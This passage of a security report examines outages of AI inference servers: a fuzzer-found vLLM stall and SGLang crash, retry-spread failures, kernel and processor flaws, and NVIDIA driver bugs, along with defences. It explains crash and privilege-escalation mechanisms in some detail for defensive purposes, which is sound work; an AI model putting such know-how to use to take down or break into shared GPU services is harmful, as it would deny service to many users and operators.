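To measure one of the slowdowns, Zhao and colleagues connected eight ordinary clients and one attacker to a vLLM server. The attacker sent the same valid request over and over, one at a time. The paper leaves out the request's settings so that readers cannot copy the attack.

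Before the attack, the ordinary clients completed 3,618 requests and typically waited 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of the clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server did not crash or report an error, and the median wait returned to 12.2 milliseconds once the attacker stopped.

The paper reports a 1,361-fold increase, although the two medians give about 1,550. Either figure is a poor measure of the damage, because it covers only the few requests that got through, and most users would have seen no answer. The multiple is also large partly because the starting time was very short. A large model might take half a second to produce its first token without any attack, so the same 19-second wait would be about a 40-fold increase but just as useless to the person waiting.

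The GPU was idle for part of the attack. All requests on a vLLM server depend on one loop in the engine core process, which runs on the CPU and gives the GPU its next piece of work. The attacker's request added to the work this loop had to do for every token. When the team traced the loop, they found that the operating system kept taking it off the CPU, and each time every user's request stopped. vLLM's scheduling methods for keeping one long request from holding up short ones run inside the same loop, so they can't help while it is paused, and a faster GPU wouldn't help much either.

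Simply asking for very long answers is a weak attack. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) filled 50–75% of a vLLM server's workload with requests designed to make the model produce very long answers, and other users waited only 3–5.7% longer for their first token. The delay was small because the server uses continuous batching, which updates the group of running requests after every token. When a short request finishes, a waiting one takes its slot immediately, while the long request occupies only its own slot. As long as memory is free and the server is not close to full load, the average delay to another user is at most the time needed to process the attacker's prompt divided by the number of slots. With 16 slots and a prompt that takes 0.8 seconds to process, the limit is 0.05 seconds, however long the answer gets.

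The protection fails when the KV cache fills up. The server then admits requests in order of arrival, so if the next one needs 100 blocks of cache and only 60 are free, a request behind it that needs five also has to wait. The server may also pause a running request, discard its cached data and recompute it later. An attacker can trigger this with a few extra tokens, making the server recompute thousands. Wang and colleagues, with only the access any customer has, used both effects to raise other users' wait for the first token to between 75 and 742 times normal. A scheduler could let small requests skip ahead, but then large ones might wait indefinitely.

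This second attack may not exploit a flaw, since the server does what its designers intended and more GPU memory would make the attack harder. The stall that GRIEF found is easier to call a flaw, because one client sending one request at a time should not be able to stop a server whose GPU has spare capacity.

### The delayed crash in SGLang

GRIEF took about two minutes to find a crash in SGLang. The crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a shared model to a particular customer or task. A server can keep several adapters in memory and apply different ones to requests in the same batch, up to a fixed number.

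SGLang's scheduler tracks which adapters are in use, and a separate component, the LoRA manager, loads them. The two fell out of sync when the cache was nearly full, prompts varied in length, and requests for several adapters arrived together, some in a quick burst. The server could handle each of these conditions alone, but when they coincided, the scheduler built a batch that exceeded the limit on adapters. The LoRA manager contains an assertion, a check that stops the program if something that should always be true is false, and it ended the server process.

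SGLang could go on processing other requests for a while before it crashed, so the log showed normal work and successful replies until then. An engineer who looked at the last request before the crash would probably blame the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues could find the cause because GRIEF had recorded the whole sequence of requests, and replaying it crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

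The assertion may have prevented something worse, since a server that continued with the wrong adapters might have returned wrong answers without anyone noticing. But rejecting the invalid batch and keeping the process running would have been better.

vLLM has had a comparable bug. It can use speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model then checks them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a combination of requests that made this feature produce a token outside the model's vocabulary. The worker crashed, and all clients lost the service until someone or something restarted it. SGLang's scheduler also had a further denial-of-service flaw in versions up to 0.5.19, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026), though nothing connects that flaw to GRIEF's.

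### Why replicas may not help

Operators run several replicas so that the service survives if one fails. This works well for a broken fan or a worn-out memory chip, because such faults rarely strike all the machines at once. But replicas that run the same version of the server software share its bugs, so a request that crashes one will usually crash the others. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and some call the request a "query of death".

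The load balancer, which distributes requests among the replicas, can spread a crash by retrying the request that caused it. Suppose a service has four replicas and its load balancer retries a failed request up to three times. A user sends a request that crashes the first replica. The load balancer detects only a broken connection, which looks the same as a hardware failure, so it sends the request to the second replica, then the third and the fourth. This one request takes down the whole service, probably within seconds, and each replica may need minutes to reload its weights. If the service also keeps unfinished requests in a queue, the first replica to recover may receive the same request again.

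A user could trigger this by accident with an unusual photo, and many client programs retry automatically even if the load balancer doesn't.

Retries have a different effect on the failures that GRIEF found. In the vLLM stall, the attacker's request finishes normally, so nothing resends it. The requests that time out belong to other users, and retrying them on another replica helps unless the attacker is using that replica too. The SGLang crash depends on a combination of requests, so resending one of them would probably do no harm. But when a replica crashes, the load balancer may resend all of its unfinished requests in a burst to replicas that are already taking on extra load. A full cache and a burst of arrivals were among the conditions for the original crash, so a second crash is plausible, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

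An operator could run some replicas on vLLM and others on SGLang, since a request that crashes one may be harmless to the other. But the operator would then have to maintain two systems, and the ShadowMQ flaws showed that they share some code.

### Defences, and what a paying customer can still do

Authentication, which requires each client to prove who it is, keeps strangers from reaching most of the Triton and vLLM flaws above. But Ferris notes that many operators put the login check in the application and leave the inference server open on an internal network. Anyone who gets onto that network can skip the check. The check can also fail. According to NixOS, a weakness in the web-server software that vLLM relied on let clients bypass its authentication in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. In May, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced a fix for an authentication bypass in Triton,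 and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) recorded another in July.

Authentication doesn't block an attack by a paying customer, who has a valid login, but it lets the operator suspend the account afterwards if the operator can identify it. The delayed SGLang crash shows how hard that can be. Judging by GRIEF's records, operators could make it easier by logging when each request arrived and ended, how long its prompt was and which adapter it used, without having to store what customers wrote.

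Input limits are the best protection against requests that use too much memory, and they apply to customers and strangers alike. They must measure the right quantity at the right time, and vLLM has several times failed to do this. Its transcription feature measured a sound file before unpacking it but not after. Versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 read the whole upload into memory before checking whether it was too big, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-55646*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34755* describes a way of submitting video frames that bypassed vLLM's limit on their number. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) covers two features that, until version 0.26.0, processed data from logged-in customers before applying any of the usual limits. Other projects have the same problem. On 26 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-137657* (2026) reported that strangers could exhaust the memory of LMDeploy servers.

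Limits are much less effective against valid requests in harmful combinations. The attacker in the vLLM stall stayed within every limit the server had, and a cap on simultaneous requests would have made no difference because there was only ever one. Once operators know which setting causes the problem, they can restrict it, as Microsoft's engineers did in the overload incident described earlier. Until then, they could try to measure how much processor time each customer's requests take from the shared loop and slow down the heaviest users. Charging by the token would not account for that processor time.

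Restricting retries is easy and would stop the load balancer from sending a request that crashes servers to every replica. A reasonable rule is to retry once, on a different replica, and to set aside any request that was running during two crashes. A few harmless requests will fail under this rule when the hardware is at fault. A customer who wants to cause an outage can send the request again by hand, so this defence mainly gives the operator time to find the account.

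Process isolation means running risky work in a separate process with its own memory limit. If the process that decodes images or audio crashes, only the requests it is handling fail, and the model keeps running. Isolation would contain many of the crashes described here, whoever sent the request. It cannot contain a bug in the scheduler or the main engine loop, because every request on the replica passes through them.

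Patching removes a flaw for everyone, but only after somebody has found and fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) describes a denial-of-service flaw in vLLM 0.19.0. An exploit was public in May, when the proposed fix had not yet been accepted. Operators can also look for flaws themselves by running a tool such as GRIEF on a test copy of their service, with their own model and settings.

Giving customers separate replicas is the most reliable way to protect them from each other when a bug has not yet been found. An attacker can then stall or crash only the replicas that serve their own account, provided that the load balancer never retries a failed request on another customer's replicas. This is expensive, because much of an inference server's efficiency comes from batching many customers' requests together, and a small customer would leave a dedicated GPU idle most of the day. A cheaper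 compromise is to divide customers into a few groups, such as new and established accounts, so that an attack reaches only part of the service.

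## Failures of the host operating system and processor

Giving each customer a separate replica, or running an image decoder in its own process, contains failures only while the underlying kernel keeps running. Ordinary containers on the same machine share a kernel, so one kernel flaw can stop every model on that machine.

When an inference server crashes, the kernel frees the server's memory, closes its connections and lets another program restart it, but nothing on the machine can do the same for the kernel when the kernel itself crashes.

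### Panics and oopses

In a kernel panic, the kernel halts the machine to stop an error from spreading, for example to files on disk. According to Sysctl Explorer's *panic_on_oops*, a reference page for one Linux setting, the machine then reboots automatically only if the operator has configured it to. Otherwise it stays down until someone resets it.

An oops is a milder response than a panic. The kernel logs the error, kills the running task and tries to carry on. The dead task may have held memory or locks that the kernel can't recover, and Wikipedia's *Linux kernel oops* notes that a panic often follows when the system tries to use these lost resources. If an oops kills a vLLM worker that held a lock inside the kernel, the replacement worker might wait for that lock forever while the machine still responds to network checks and appears healthy.

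Operators can set the kernel to panic at the first oops, and Oracle's *Parameters That Control Kernel Panics* lists this as the default in Oracle Linux. In a service with several machines, this is often better for availability than letting the damaged machine keep running, because a load balancer can easily detect a dead machine but may keep sending requests to a damaged one. Oracle requires this setting for clusters that use its shared file system, for much the same reason.

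The drawback of panicking on every oops is that an attacker who can cause one at will can take down the whole machine each time. Kernels that continue after an oops may still panic after a set number of them, 10,000 by default. This limit exists because an attacker could otherwise repeat a small leak until it became exploitable.

### CrackArmor, a crash that a container can cause

In March 2026 the security company Qualys disclosed nine flaws in AppArmor, a part of the Linux kernel that restricts what individual programs may do. Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE turn it on by default. *CrackArmor* (Abbasi, 2026) dates the problem to a 2017 kernel version and counts over 12.6 million business systems with AppArmor enabled. That figure measures how common AppArmor is, not how many of those systems an attacker could reach.

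One of the nine flaws, CVE-2026-23404, can crash the machine. AppArmor stores a program's rules in a profile, and profiles can contain other profiles. To delete a profile, the kernel used a function that called itself for each level of nesting. Each call used some of the kernel's stack, a working area of only about 16 KB on most servers, so deep enough nesting exhausted it. A guard area next to the stack detects the overflow and makes the kernel panic. As with SGLang's assertion, the check probably prevents something worse, but everyone on the machine loses service. The fix replaces the recursive calls with a loop.

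Abbasi writes that any local user can exploit the flaws without administrator rights. Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) specifies that on a machine without containers, an attacker has to trick a program with administrator rights into passing on the harmful instructions. Qualys did this with su, a standard tool for switching accounts, but su asks for a password, and the accounts that run background services often don't have one. An intruder who took over an inference server running under such an account would need another way to exploit the flaws.

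According to Ubuntu, a container built by the attacker needs no such helper. This matters most to cloud companies whose tenants supply their own containers. Ubuntu's list of affected kernels includes those it builds for NVIDIA systems, so the flaw also affected GPU servers. Neither Ubuntu nor Abbasi reports that anyone has used the flaw to stop an inference service.

An attacker can also use the flaws to cause an outage without a crash, by loading a profile that forbids a program to do anything. Abbasi gives the example of blocking the remote login service, which would lock out administrators who might have to fix a later problem.

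Ubuntu released updates to su and sudo that work without a reboot, but for machines running hostile containers it recommended a new kernel as the only remedy. *AppArmor user's please update your kernels immediately* (Johansen, 2026) offered one alternative for the flaw that lets users gain administrator rights, disabling AppArmor, but this would also remove the restrictions AppArmor places on every other program.

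Ubuntu's automatic updates install a new kernel within about a day of its release, but the machine keeps running the old one until it reboots. An operator who checks only the installed packages, and not the version of the running kernel, could therefore wrongly conclude that a machine is safe.

### What containers, sandboxes and virtual machines contain

Tenants' code can do less damage if it never directly calls the kernel of the host, the physical machine it runs on. **Sandboxed containers** prevent these direct calls. Google's gVisor, for instance, handles most of a program's kernel requests in a separate process and passes only a limited set to the host's kernel. Kata Containers runs each container in a small **virtual machine** (VM), which behaves like a complete computer and has its own kernel, the guest kernel.

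| Where the tenant's code runs | Which kernel it calls | What a crash of that kernel stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary container | The host's | Every model on the machine |
| Sandboxed container | A substitute, or a small VM's | Usually that container |
| Virtual machine | The VM's own | That VM |

A tenant who triggered the AppArmor panic inside a VM would crash only their own guest kernel. gVisor would probably block the attack too, since the tenant's code would use a substitute kernel that doesn't include AppArmor. But a gVisor container that uses a GPU still has to send commands to NVIDIA's driver in the host kernel, and that driver also has flaws.

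VMs also rely on software in the host. OpenNET's *PwnEscape* (October 2026) described a flaw in Linux's network code that let a guest run code in the host's kernel, where it could presumably also halt the machine. The researchers demonstrated it with KVM, the virtual machine system built into Linux. VMs make it much harder for one tenant to crash another, but operators still have to patch the host.

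### Reptar and later processor flaws

All the VMs on a machine also share its physical processor. In August 2023, Google's researchers found Reptar (CVE-2023-23583), a defect in several Intel processor models that let a guest crash its host.

Hussin (2023) explains in *The Tale of Google's Response to Reptar CPU Vulnerability* that an unprivileged program inside a VM could cause a machine check exception, the processor's signal of a hardware fault. The host then crashed, taking other customers' VMs with it. An operator who didn't know about Reptar might well have blamed the crash on a worn-out processor and replaced it unnecessarily.

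Intel's notice, *CVE-2023-23583* (Gomez Iglesias, 2023), gave the flaw a severity of 8.8 and warned that an attacker might also gain higher privileges in limited cases. According to Hussin, researchers had managed only to cause a denial of service.

Google first tried switching off the processor feature that contained the defect. This worked but slowed the machines too much. Intel then supplied new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that control how it carries out a program's commands. Google could have installed it through a BIOS update, which interrupts service, but chose to load it into running processors. After testing the microcode, Google's engineers loaded it on all of the company's servers while watching for anomalies, and customers noticed nothing. Intel and Google kept the flaw secret until the fix was ready, and Intel disclosed it that November.

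AMD's *Guest Initiated Machine Check Errors*, published on 24 February 2026, covers a comparable defect, CVE-2023-31364, in the unit that controls how devices access memory. A malicious guest could flood the host with writes and cause a fatal machine check, again stopping every VM on the machine. AMD scored it 8.3 and told customers to get a BIOS update from their server's manufacturer. Installing the update normally requires taking each machine out of service for a while, which Google avoided with Reptar.

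Two other AMD problems are less relevant here. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52534* (2026) describes a microcode flaw that let a guest write to the host's memory, but the stated risk is corrupted data, not an outage. Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking service, lists a kernel fix for random host reboots on some AMD desktop processors. Two virtualization instructions that those chips were never meant to offer caused the reboots, so the kernel's developers stopped using them.

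### Reboots and live patches

To update the kernel on an inference server, the operator has to stop sending it requests, let it finish the ones in progress, reboot it, and wait for the model to load again.

Suppose updating a machine takes 20 minutes and the operator has 100 machines. Updating five at a time takes 20 rounds, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, during which the service has 5% less capacity. An operator with some spare machines can manage that. Updating all 100 at once would take 20 minutes, but the service would be offline during that time.

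A GPU server may also restart without a usable GPU after a kernel update. An Ubuntu notice about the AppArmor fixes, reproduced by Linux Compatible, warned that third-party kernel modules had to be recompiled and reinstalled to match the new kernel. A standard upgrade does this automatically, but an operator who has removed Ubuntu's standard kernel packages has to do it by hand. NVIDIA's driver includes such modules, so if this step fails, the server might boot normally but be unable to run a model.

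Live patching avoids the reboot by changing code while the system is running. Google's Reptar repair did this for microcode. Linux can patch its kernel similarly, by redirecting calls from a faulty function to a corrected one. This suits small fixes, but it is much harder when a fix changes the layout of the kernel's data, because memory already holds data in the old layout. A live patch also runs with the kernel's full privileges, so a mistake in it can crash the machine.

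### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike accidentally caused the best-known failure from a faulty privileged update on 19 July 2024. Its security software watches for intrusions, partly through a driver in the Windows kernel, and new detection rules for that software crashed the machines that received them. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

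CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that had 21 fields to compare with activity on the machine, although the driver supplied only 20 values. Every earlier rule of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the driver never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules did check that field, which made the driver read past the end of its list and reach an invalid memory address. This crashed Windows, whereas the same mistake in an ordinary program would have crashed only that program.

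Several checks could have caught the error. CrowdStrike's program for validating new rules relied on the false assumption that the driver would supply 21 values. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the last field, as the earlier rules had. Four earlier sets of rules, released in March and April, had worked without trouble, which made the company overconfident.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the software itself in stages and let customers delay them, but it sent out the rules through a separate, faster path that bypassed both precautions. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the faulty rules after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received them, but machines that had already crashed needed separate repair, much of it by hand. The number of Windows machines online did not return to about 99%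 of its usual level until 29 July.

The CrowdStrike update did not affect Linux or Mac machines, so it shows how a privileged update can fail but is not a known case of an inference outage. For a service that ran the software on all its machines, it would have been a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages, pausing between stages to look for problems, and lets customers decide when to receive them.

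### Updates that interrupted AI services

OpenAI had an outage in June 2025 that affected users of its models. Late on 9 June, a scheduled daily update to the operating system on its GPU servers restarted the program that manages their network connections. This conflicted with another networking program on the same machines, and the servers lost all their network routes. According to OpenAI, nothing was wrong with the GPUs or the models, but requests couldn't reach them.

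About 5% of requests failed during the first two hours, while OpenAI moved work to other servers. Failures then rose to a peak of about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests. The engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the network on machines they could no longer reach, so they reinstalled many of the servers from a clean image. Full recovery took more than 15 hours. The Stack's *Why a "routine" Ubuntu update knocked ChatGPT offline* reports that the update was to systemd, which starts and manages Ubuntu's background services. It is unclear whether the update was a security fix.

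Two weeks later, a faulty routing rule sent much of the API's traffic to the wrong service. According to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025), most requests to the affected part of the API failed, but only for 13 minutes, because the engineers could remove the rule. Comparing the two incidents suggests that recovery time depends more on whether the operator can still undo the change remotely than on how many requests fail.

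A string of outages in November 2026 included one at Microsoft on 11 November that interrupted its AI assistant Copilot along with email and other services (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.

Six days later, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patching. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, the previous month, and Clayton said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up as expected after the repairs. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which could include patching. PHP is not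 part of the kernel, and there is no report that the outage affected an inference service, but in Clayton's account, repairing the flaws caused an outage without any attack.

### How quickly to patch

After these outages, former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). But waiting to install a fix is also risky, because attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. The Stack points out that language models make it far easier to turn a public patch into a working attack. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers already use AI in this way.

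Exploit code for a kernel flaw can become public before a Linux distribution ships the fix. Linux's developers fixed the kernel flaw CVE-2026-80521 on 6 August 2026. On 22 September, the security firm DepthFirst published code that used it to take control of a machine from inside an ordinary container. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Ubuntu still listed its two latest long-term releases as vulnerable the next day. There was no confirmed attack, but even an operator who installed every Ubuntu update immediately would have been exposed. The best temporary defence was probably to move untrusted containers into VMs.

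In a staged rollout, the operator updates a few machines first, watches them, and then continues with larger groups. This is compatible with prompt patching, though people often present the two as opposites, because most of the benefit comes in the first few hours. CrowdStrike's rules crashed a machine the next time Windows reported a relevant event, and OpenAI's update cut servers off as soon as it restarted the network program. If either company had tried its update on 1% of its machines and waited an hour or two, it would very likely have noticed the fault. Even an urgent fix can usually wait that long. The test machines should have the same GPUs and networking software as the rest and should serve real requests, since OpenAI's problem came from a conflict between the update and the company's own software.

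Staging works much less well for defects that stay hidden. CrowdStrike's miscount was present from February to July, and Microsoft's network fix had been in use for months before it caused trouble. No operator can hold back a security fix for that long. Preparing for recovery helps in these cases, for example by keeping the previous kernel installed, having a way into a machine that doesn't depend on its normal network, and leaving some spare capacity.

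OpenAI responded to its outage by replacing automatic daily updates on its GPU servers with controlled, scheduled ones. This is sensible only if someone then schedules them, because kernel flaws stay unpatched on a machine that never updates. The machines that run tenants' containers should come first, ideally within a day or two of a fix, since a tenant can attack the kernel directly. An operator that runs only its own software can update more slowly, because an outsider would first have to break into the inference server. But ShadowMQ and similar flaws have given outsiders many ways to do that, so a week is a safer limit than a month.

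## A flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver

Tenants who rent a GPU can reach the kernel through NVIDIA's driver, a route other tenants don't have. A bug in the driver's kernel modules can do as much damage as one in the kernel itself. In October 2025 the French security company Quarkslab disclosed two such bugs. One lets an ordinary program freeze most of the driver, probably until someone reboots the machine.

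### How a program reaches the GPU

Linux represents each GPU as a device file, such as /dev/nvidia0. The file has a name and permissions like any other, but when a program opens it, the kernel connects the program to the driver instead of to data on a disk. The program can then send the driver requests called ioctls, each made up of a command number and some data.

CUDA programs normally need two of the driver's kernel modules. The main one, nvidia, controls the GPU and allocates memory. The other, nvidia-uvm, has its own device file and provides unified virtual memory, which lets the CPU and the GPU use the same addresses for the same data.

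A vLLM worker sends these requests through NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, but a program can also send requests directly, so the kernel modules have to handle any request a program could send, including ones the libraries never would. Users without administrator rights can open most of the device files. NVIDIA has published an open-source version of its Linux kernel modules since 2022, and since 2024 it has recommended that version for servers as well as consumer hardware. Quarkslab's researchers used definitions from the published code to write their own requests.

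A container that uses a GPU also gets these device files, because CUDA needs them. The container's requests go to the modules in the shared host kernel. Someone who can only send prompts would first need a flaw like ShadowMQ to run code on the server.

### How CVE-2025-23300 freezes the driver

The driver keeps a record of each block of memory it allocates, including a pointer to the GPU that the block belongs to. Some blocks belong to no GPU, so their pointer is null. When a program asked nvidia-uvm to map one of these blocks, the driver used the null pointer without checking it, which caused a kernel oops.

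The kernel killed the task that had made the request. That task was holding several of the driver's locks, which prevent two tasks from changing the same data at once, and nothing released them. Quarkslab found that most new calls to the driver then hung indefinitely.

The researchers tested the flaw on a ThinkPad laptop with a small NVIDIA T550 GPU, running Ubuntu 24.04. This hardware is very different from an inference server, but the laptop used the open driver package that Ubuntu builds for servers (version 570.86.15), so a server with the same package would run the same faulty code. According to heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*, administrators also had to install the October update for Tesla, NVIDIA's data-centre line. An inference server would therefore very likely freeze in the same way.

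It is less certain how much of the server would freeze, because Quarkslab tested a laptop with one NVIDIA GPU, and inference servers often have eight. A single copy of the driver manages all of them, and some of its locks cover the whole driver, so one tenant's oops would probably block calls to every GPU in the machine.

### What would happen to a running model

Quarkslab observed new calls to the driver but not a running model. A model that was already running would probably keep answering for a while, because CUDA programs usually submit computations to the GPU directly, without a request to the Linux kernel for each one, and vLLM reserves most of its GPU memory when it starts. When the worker next needed the driver, perhaps to allocate more memory, it would wait for a lock that nothing would release, and users would see the service hang.

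Restarting the inference server probably wouldn't help. Linux often cannot kill a process that is waiting for a lock inside the kernel, so the old worker might remain and keep its GPU memory. The new worker would hang while starting up. Reloading the driver would also fail, because the kernel can't unload a module that programs are still using. The operator would then have to reboot the machine, and may have to cut the power if the stuck process delays the shutdown.

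A model that never needs the driver again could run for days after the oops. The operator might discover the fault only when deploying a new version, long after the program that caused it had finished. A health check that only opens the GPU's device file would miss the problem, because opening the file still worked in Quarkslab's tests. A better check starts a new process, runs a small computation on the GPU and raises an alarm if the computation doesn't finish in time. An alert for any oops in the kernel log would reveal the fault even sooner.

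### The pointer left behind by CVE-2025-23280

For some operations, the driver puts a short record of the task on the task's kernel stack and adds the record's address to a driver-wide index. It removes the address when the operation ends. If an oops kills the task before then, the kernel frees the stack, but the address stays in the index.

The next operation to search the index may follow that address into memory the kernel has since reused, a bug called a use-after-free. In one of Quarkslab's traces, a program triggered this bug just by opening the GPU's device file after the oops. A restarted inference server or a monitoring tool would also open that file, so routine attempts at recovery could cause a second crash.

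Quarkslab also used the stale address to read and write kernel memory and gain administrator rights. This attack depends on timing, and Quarkslab expects it to usually fail on a machine under constant heavy load, as many inference servers are. However, each attempt starts by causing the oops, so even a failed attempt would leave the driver frozen.

Setting the kernel to panic at the first oops would prevent the takeover, because the machine would halt before anything could use the stale address. The panic would also immediately stop every model on the machine, including any that could have kept running, but the machine would almost certainly need a reboot anyway.

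### NVIDIA's fix and what it leaves open

Quarkslab reported both flaws on 18 June 2025. NVIDIA could not reproduce them at first, and in August it asked the researchers to delay publication until mid-January 2026. They refused because that was far beyond the customary 90 days, but agreed to wait until 23 October. NVIDIA published its bulletin, which covered six flaws, on 9 October. Quarkslab released its account with a working exploit five days later. An operator who updated drivers once a month might have been exposed to it for weeks.

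NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23300 by adding a check that skips any step requiring a GPU when the memory doesn't belong to one. For CVE-2025-23280, it moved the task's record from the stack to memory that stays allocated until the driver frees it. If an oops now kills the task, the index keeps the record's address, but the record is still there.

According to Quarkslab, though, NVIDIA seems to have moved the record only in the function where the researchers caused the oops. Other functions in the driver still kept their records on the stack, and an oops in one of those might bring back the use-after-free, but Quarkslab did not test this. An attacker would also need a new way to cause an oops at the right moment. That is plausible because the driver flaws NVIDIA disclosed in September 2026 included more null pointer errors.

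The changes Quarkslab describes also don't release a dead task's locks, so a different kernel oops could freeze the driver again even if NVIDIA had moved every record off the stack.

### Attacks on cloud servers

Valentina Palmiotti and Samuel Lovejoy of IBM's X-Force research team attacked the driver in a setting much closer to a commercial service. In their conference talk *CUDA de Grâce* (2025), they described escaping from a container and taking control of its host in Microsoft's Azure AI cloud.

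They exploited a race condition that made the driver free the same memory twice. The kernel may then give that memory to two users at once. The flaw matches CVE-2025-23282, which NVIDIA fixed in the same October update. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23282 (GCVE-0-2025-23282)* (2025) lists the Tesla drivers as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 7.0, with a high impact on availability. The talk was about taking over other tenants' work rather than causing outages, but anyone who controls the host can stop every model on it.

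The South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced on 6 December 2026 that intruders had used flaws in NVIDIA's drivers to break into its data centre in Gwangju and install malware. CCTV's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026) dates the first attempt to the early morning of 29 November. The site is South Korea's National AI Data Center, which runs AI work for around 200 institutions and companies, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026).

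The intruders got from a container to at least one hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host. NHN Cloud has not said which driver flaws they used. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the company isolated the machines used in the attack and switched off the programming interface of a compromised management tool. It restored access to its interfaces in all regions on 7 December. The response was probably more disruptive than the attack itself. There is no report that the intruders stopped any model, but a model on one of the isolated machines would have had to move or go offline.

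### NVIDIA's driver bulletins in 2026

NVIDIA's latest driver bulletin, from 7 December 2026, has one entry, CVE-2026-65152, with a severity of 8.8. NVIDIA lists denial of service among the flaw's possible effects. The driver checked permissions incorrectly, so a program with access to the GPU's device files could change memory it should only have been able to read. Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, found no information on whether attackers had used the flaw. NVIDIA credits an employee of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing.

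Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 114 flaws in the bulletin of 30 September, 98 of them in the driver and its firmware for Windows and Linux. It rates 63 of the driver flaws as high severity and 35 as medium, and lists denial of service among the possible effects. The October 2025 bulletin had listed six flaws. The increase probably has more to do with how hard people were looking for flaws than with the quality of the code.

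In between, NVIDIA released a bulletin in May. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counts 15 flaws in it, and TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14. At least four could cause a denial of service, and for two of those it is the only listed effect:

- NVD's *CVE-2026-24195* (2026) describes a missing input check in the unified memory part of the Linux driver, where CVE-2025-23300 was also found.
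- MITRE's *CVE-2026-24199* describes a race condition in a kernel module. Compilers and processors sometimes reorder memory operations to save time, and here the new order could let one task use data before another had finished preparing it.

NVIDIA released fixes for Triton and TensorRT-LLM at about the same time as the driver fixes. OSG, a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, told its members in *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the Linux driver flaws appeared the most relevant. Installing the driver update first makes sense for machines on which many researchers run their own programs. A company that only answers prompts would more sensibly start with Triton, because strangers can reach it directly.

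### Which defences work

The simplest precaution is to withhold the device files from any process that doesn't need a GPU. The API server and an image decoder that runs on the CPU usually don't need them, so an intruder who took over either one couldn't send requests directly to the driver. The model's workers and every tenant who pays for a GPU still need the files.

A sandbox such as gVisor can forward only the driver commands it recognises. This should block some unusual requests, but not attacks that exploit flaws in the commands CUDA relies on.

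Giving each tenant a separate GPU in a shared machine keeps their computations apart, but tenants in ordinary containers still share one driver. Protection from a driver flaw therefore depends mainly on whose copy of the driver each tenant can reach.

| What the tenant gets | Driver software that the tenant can reach | What a driver freeze would probably affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A container with a GPU | The host's driver | Every GPU in the machine |
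| A gVisor container with a GPU | The host's driver, through a filter | Every GPU in the machine |
| A virtual machine with a whole GPU | The virtual machine's own driver | That tenant |
| A virtual machine with part of a GPU | Its own driver, and NVIDIA's manager on the host | That tenant, or everyone sharing the GPU if the manager fails |
| A whole machine | That machine's driver | That tenant |

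If each tenant had a virtual machine with a whole GPU, a tenant who triggered either of the flaws Quarkslab found would freeze only the copy of the driver inside that virtual machine. The host could then restart the virtual machine and reset its GPU without disturbing anyone else.

The protection is weaker when several virtual machines share a GPU. NVIDIA's software for this, vGPU, includes a Virtual GPU Manager that runs on the host and serves all of them. GCVE (2025) lists a flaw in this manager, CVE-2025-23285, that let a virtual machine access resources belonging to the whole system. Denial of service is the only listed effect. The flaw scores 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the one that matches IBM's attack, because it exposes no data. But both have the same high rating for availability impact, and CVE-2025-23285 is rated easier to exploit, so an operator worried mainly about outages might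 well fix it first.

The manager has had worse flaws since. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that 16 of the 114 flaws from September 2026 were in vGPU software, including one rated 9.9 for severity in the Linux manager. Operators who divide GPUs this way should patch the manager as urgently as they would a driver shared by containers.

Updating the driver closes known flaws under any of these arrangements, but it interrupts the models. Schock points out that a new driver takes effect only after someone reloads the kernel module or reboots. Every program that uses the module has to stop first, including every tenant's programs on a shared machine. If an operator installs the new package but delays the reload, models that are already running keep working, but new ones may fail to start because NVIDIA's updated libraries no longer match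 the old module in the kernel. It is safer to install and reload in one step, on a machine that has already stopped taking requests.

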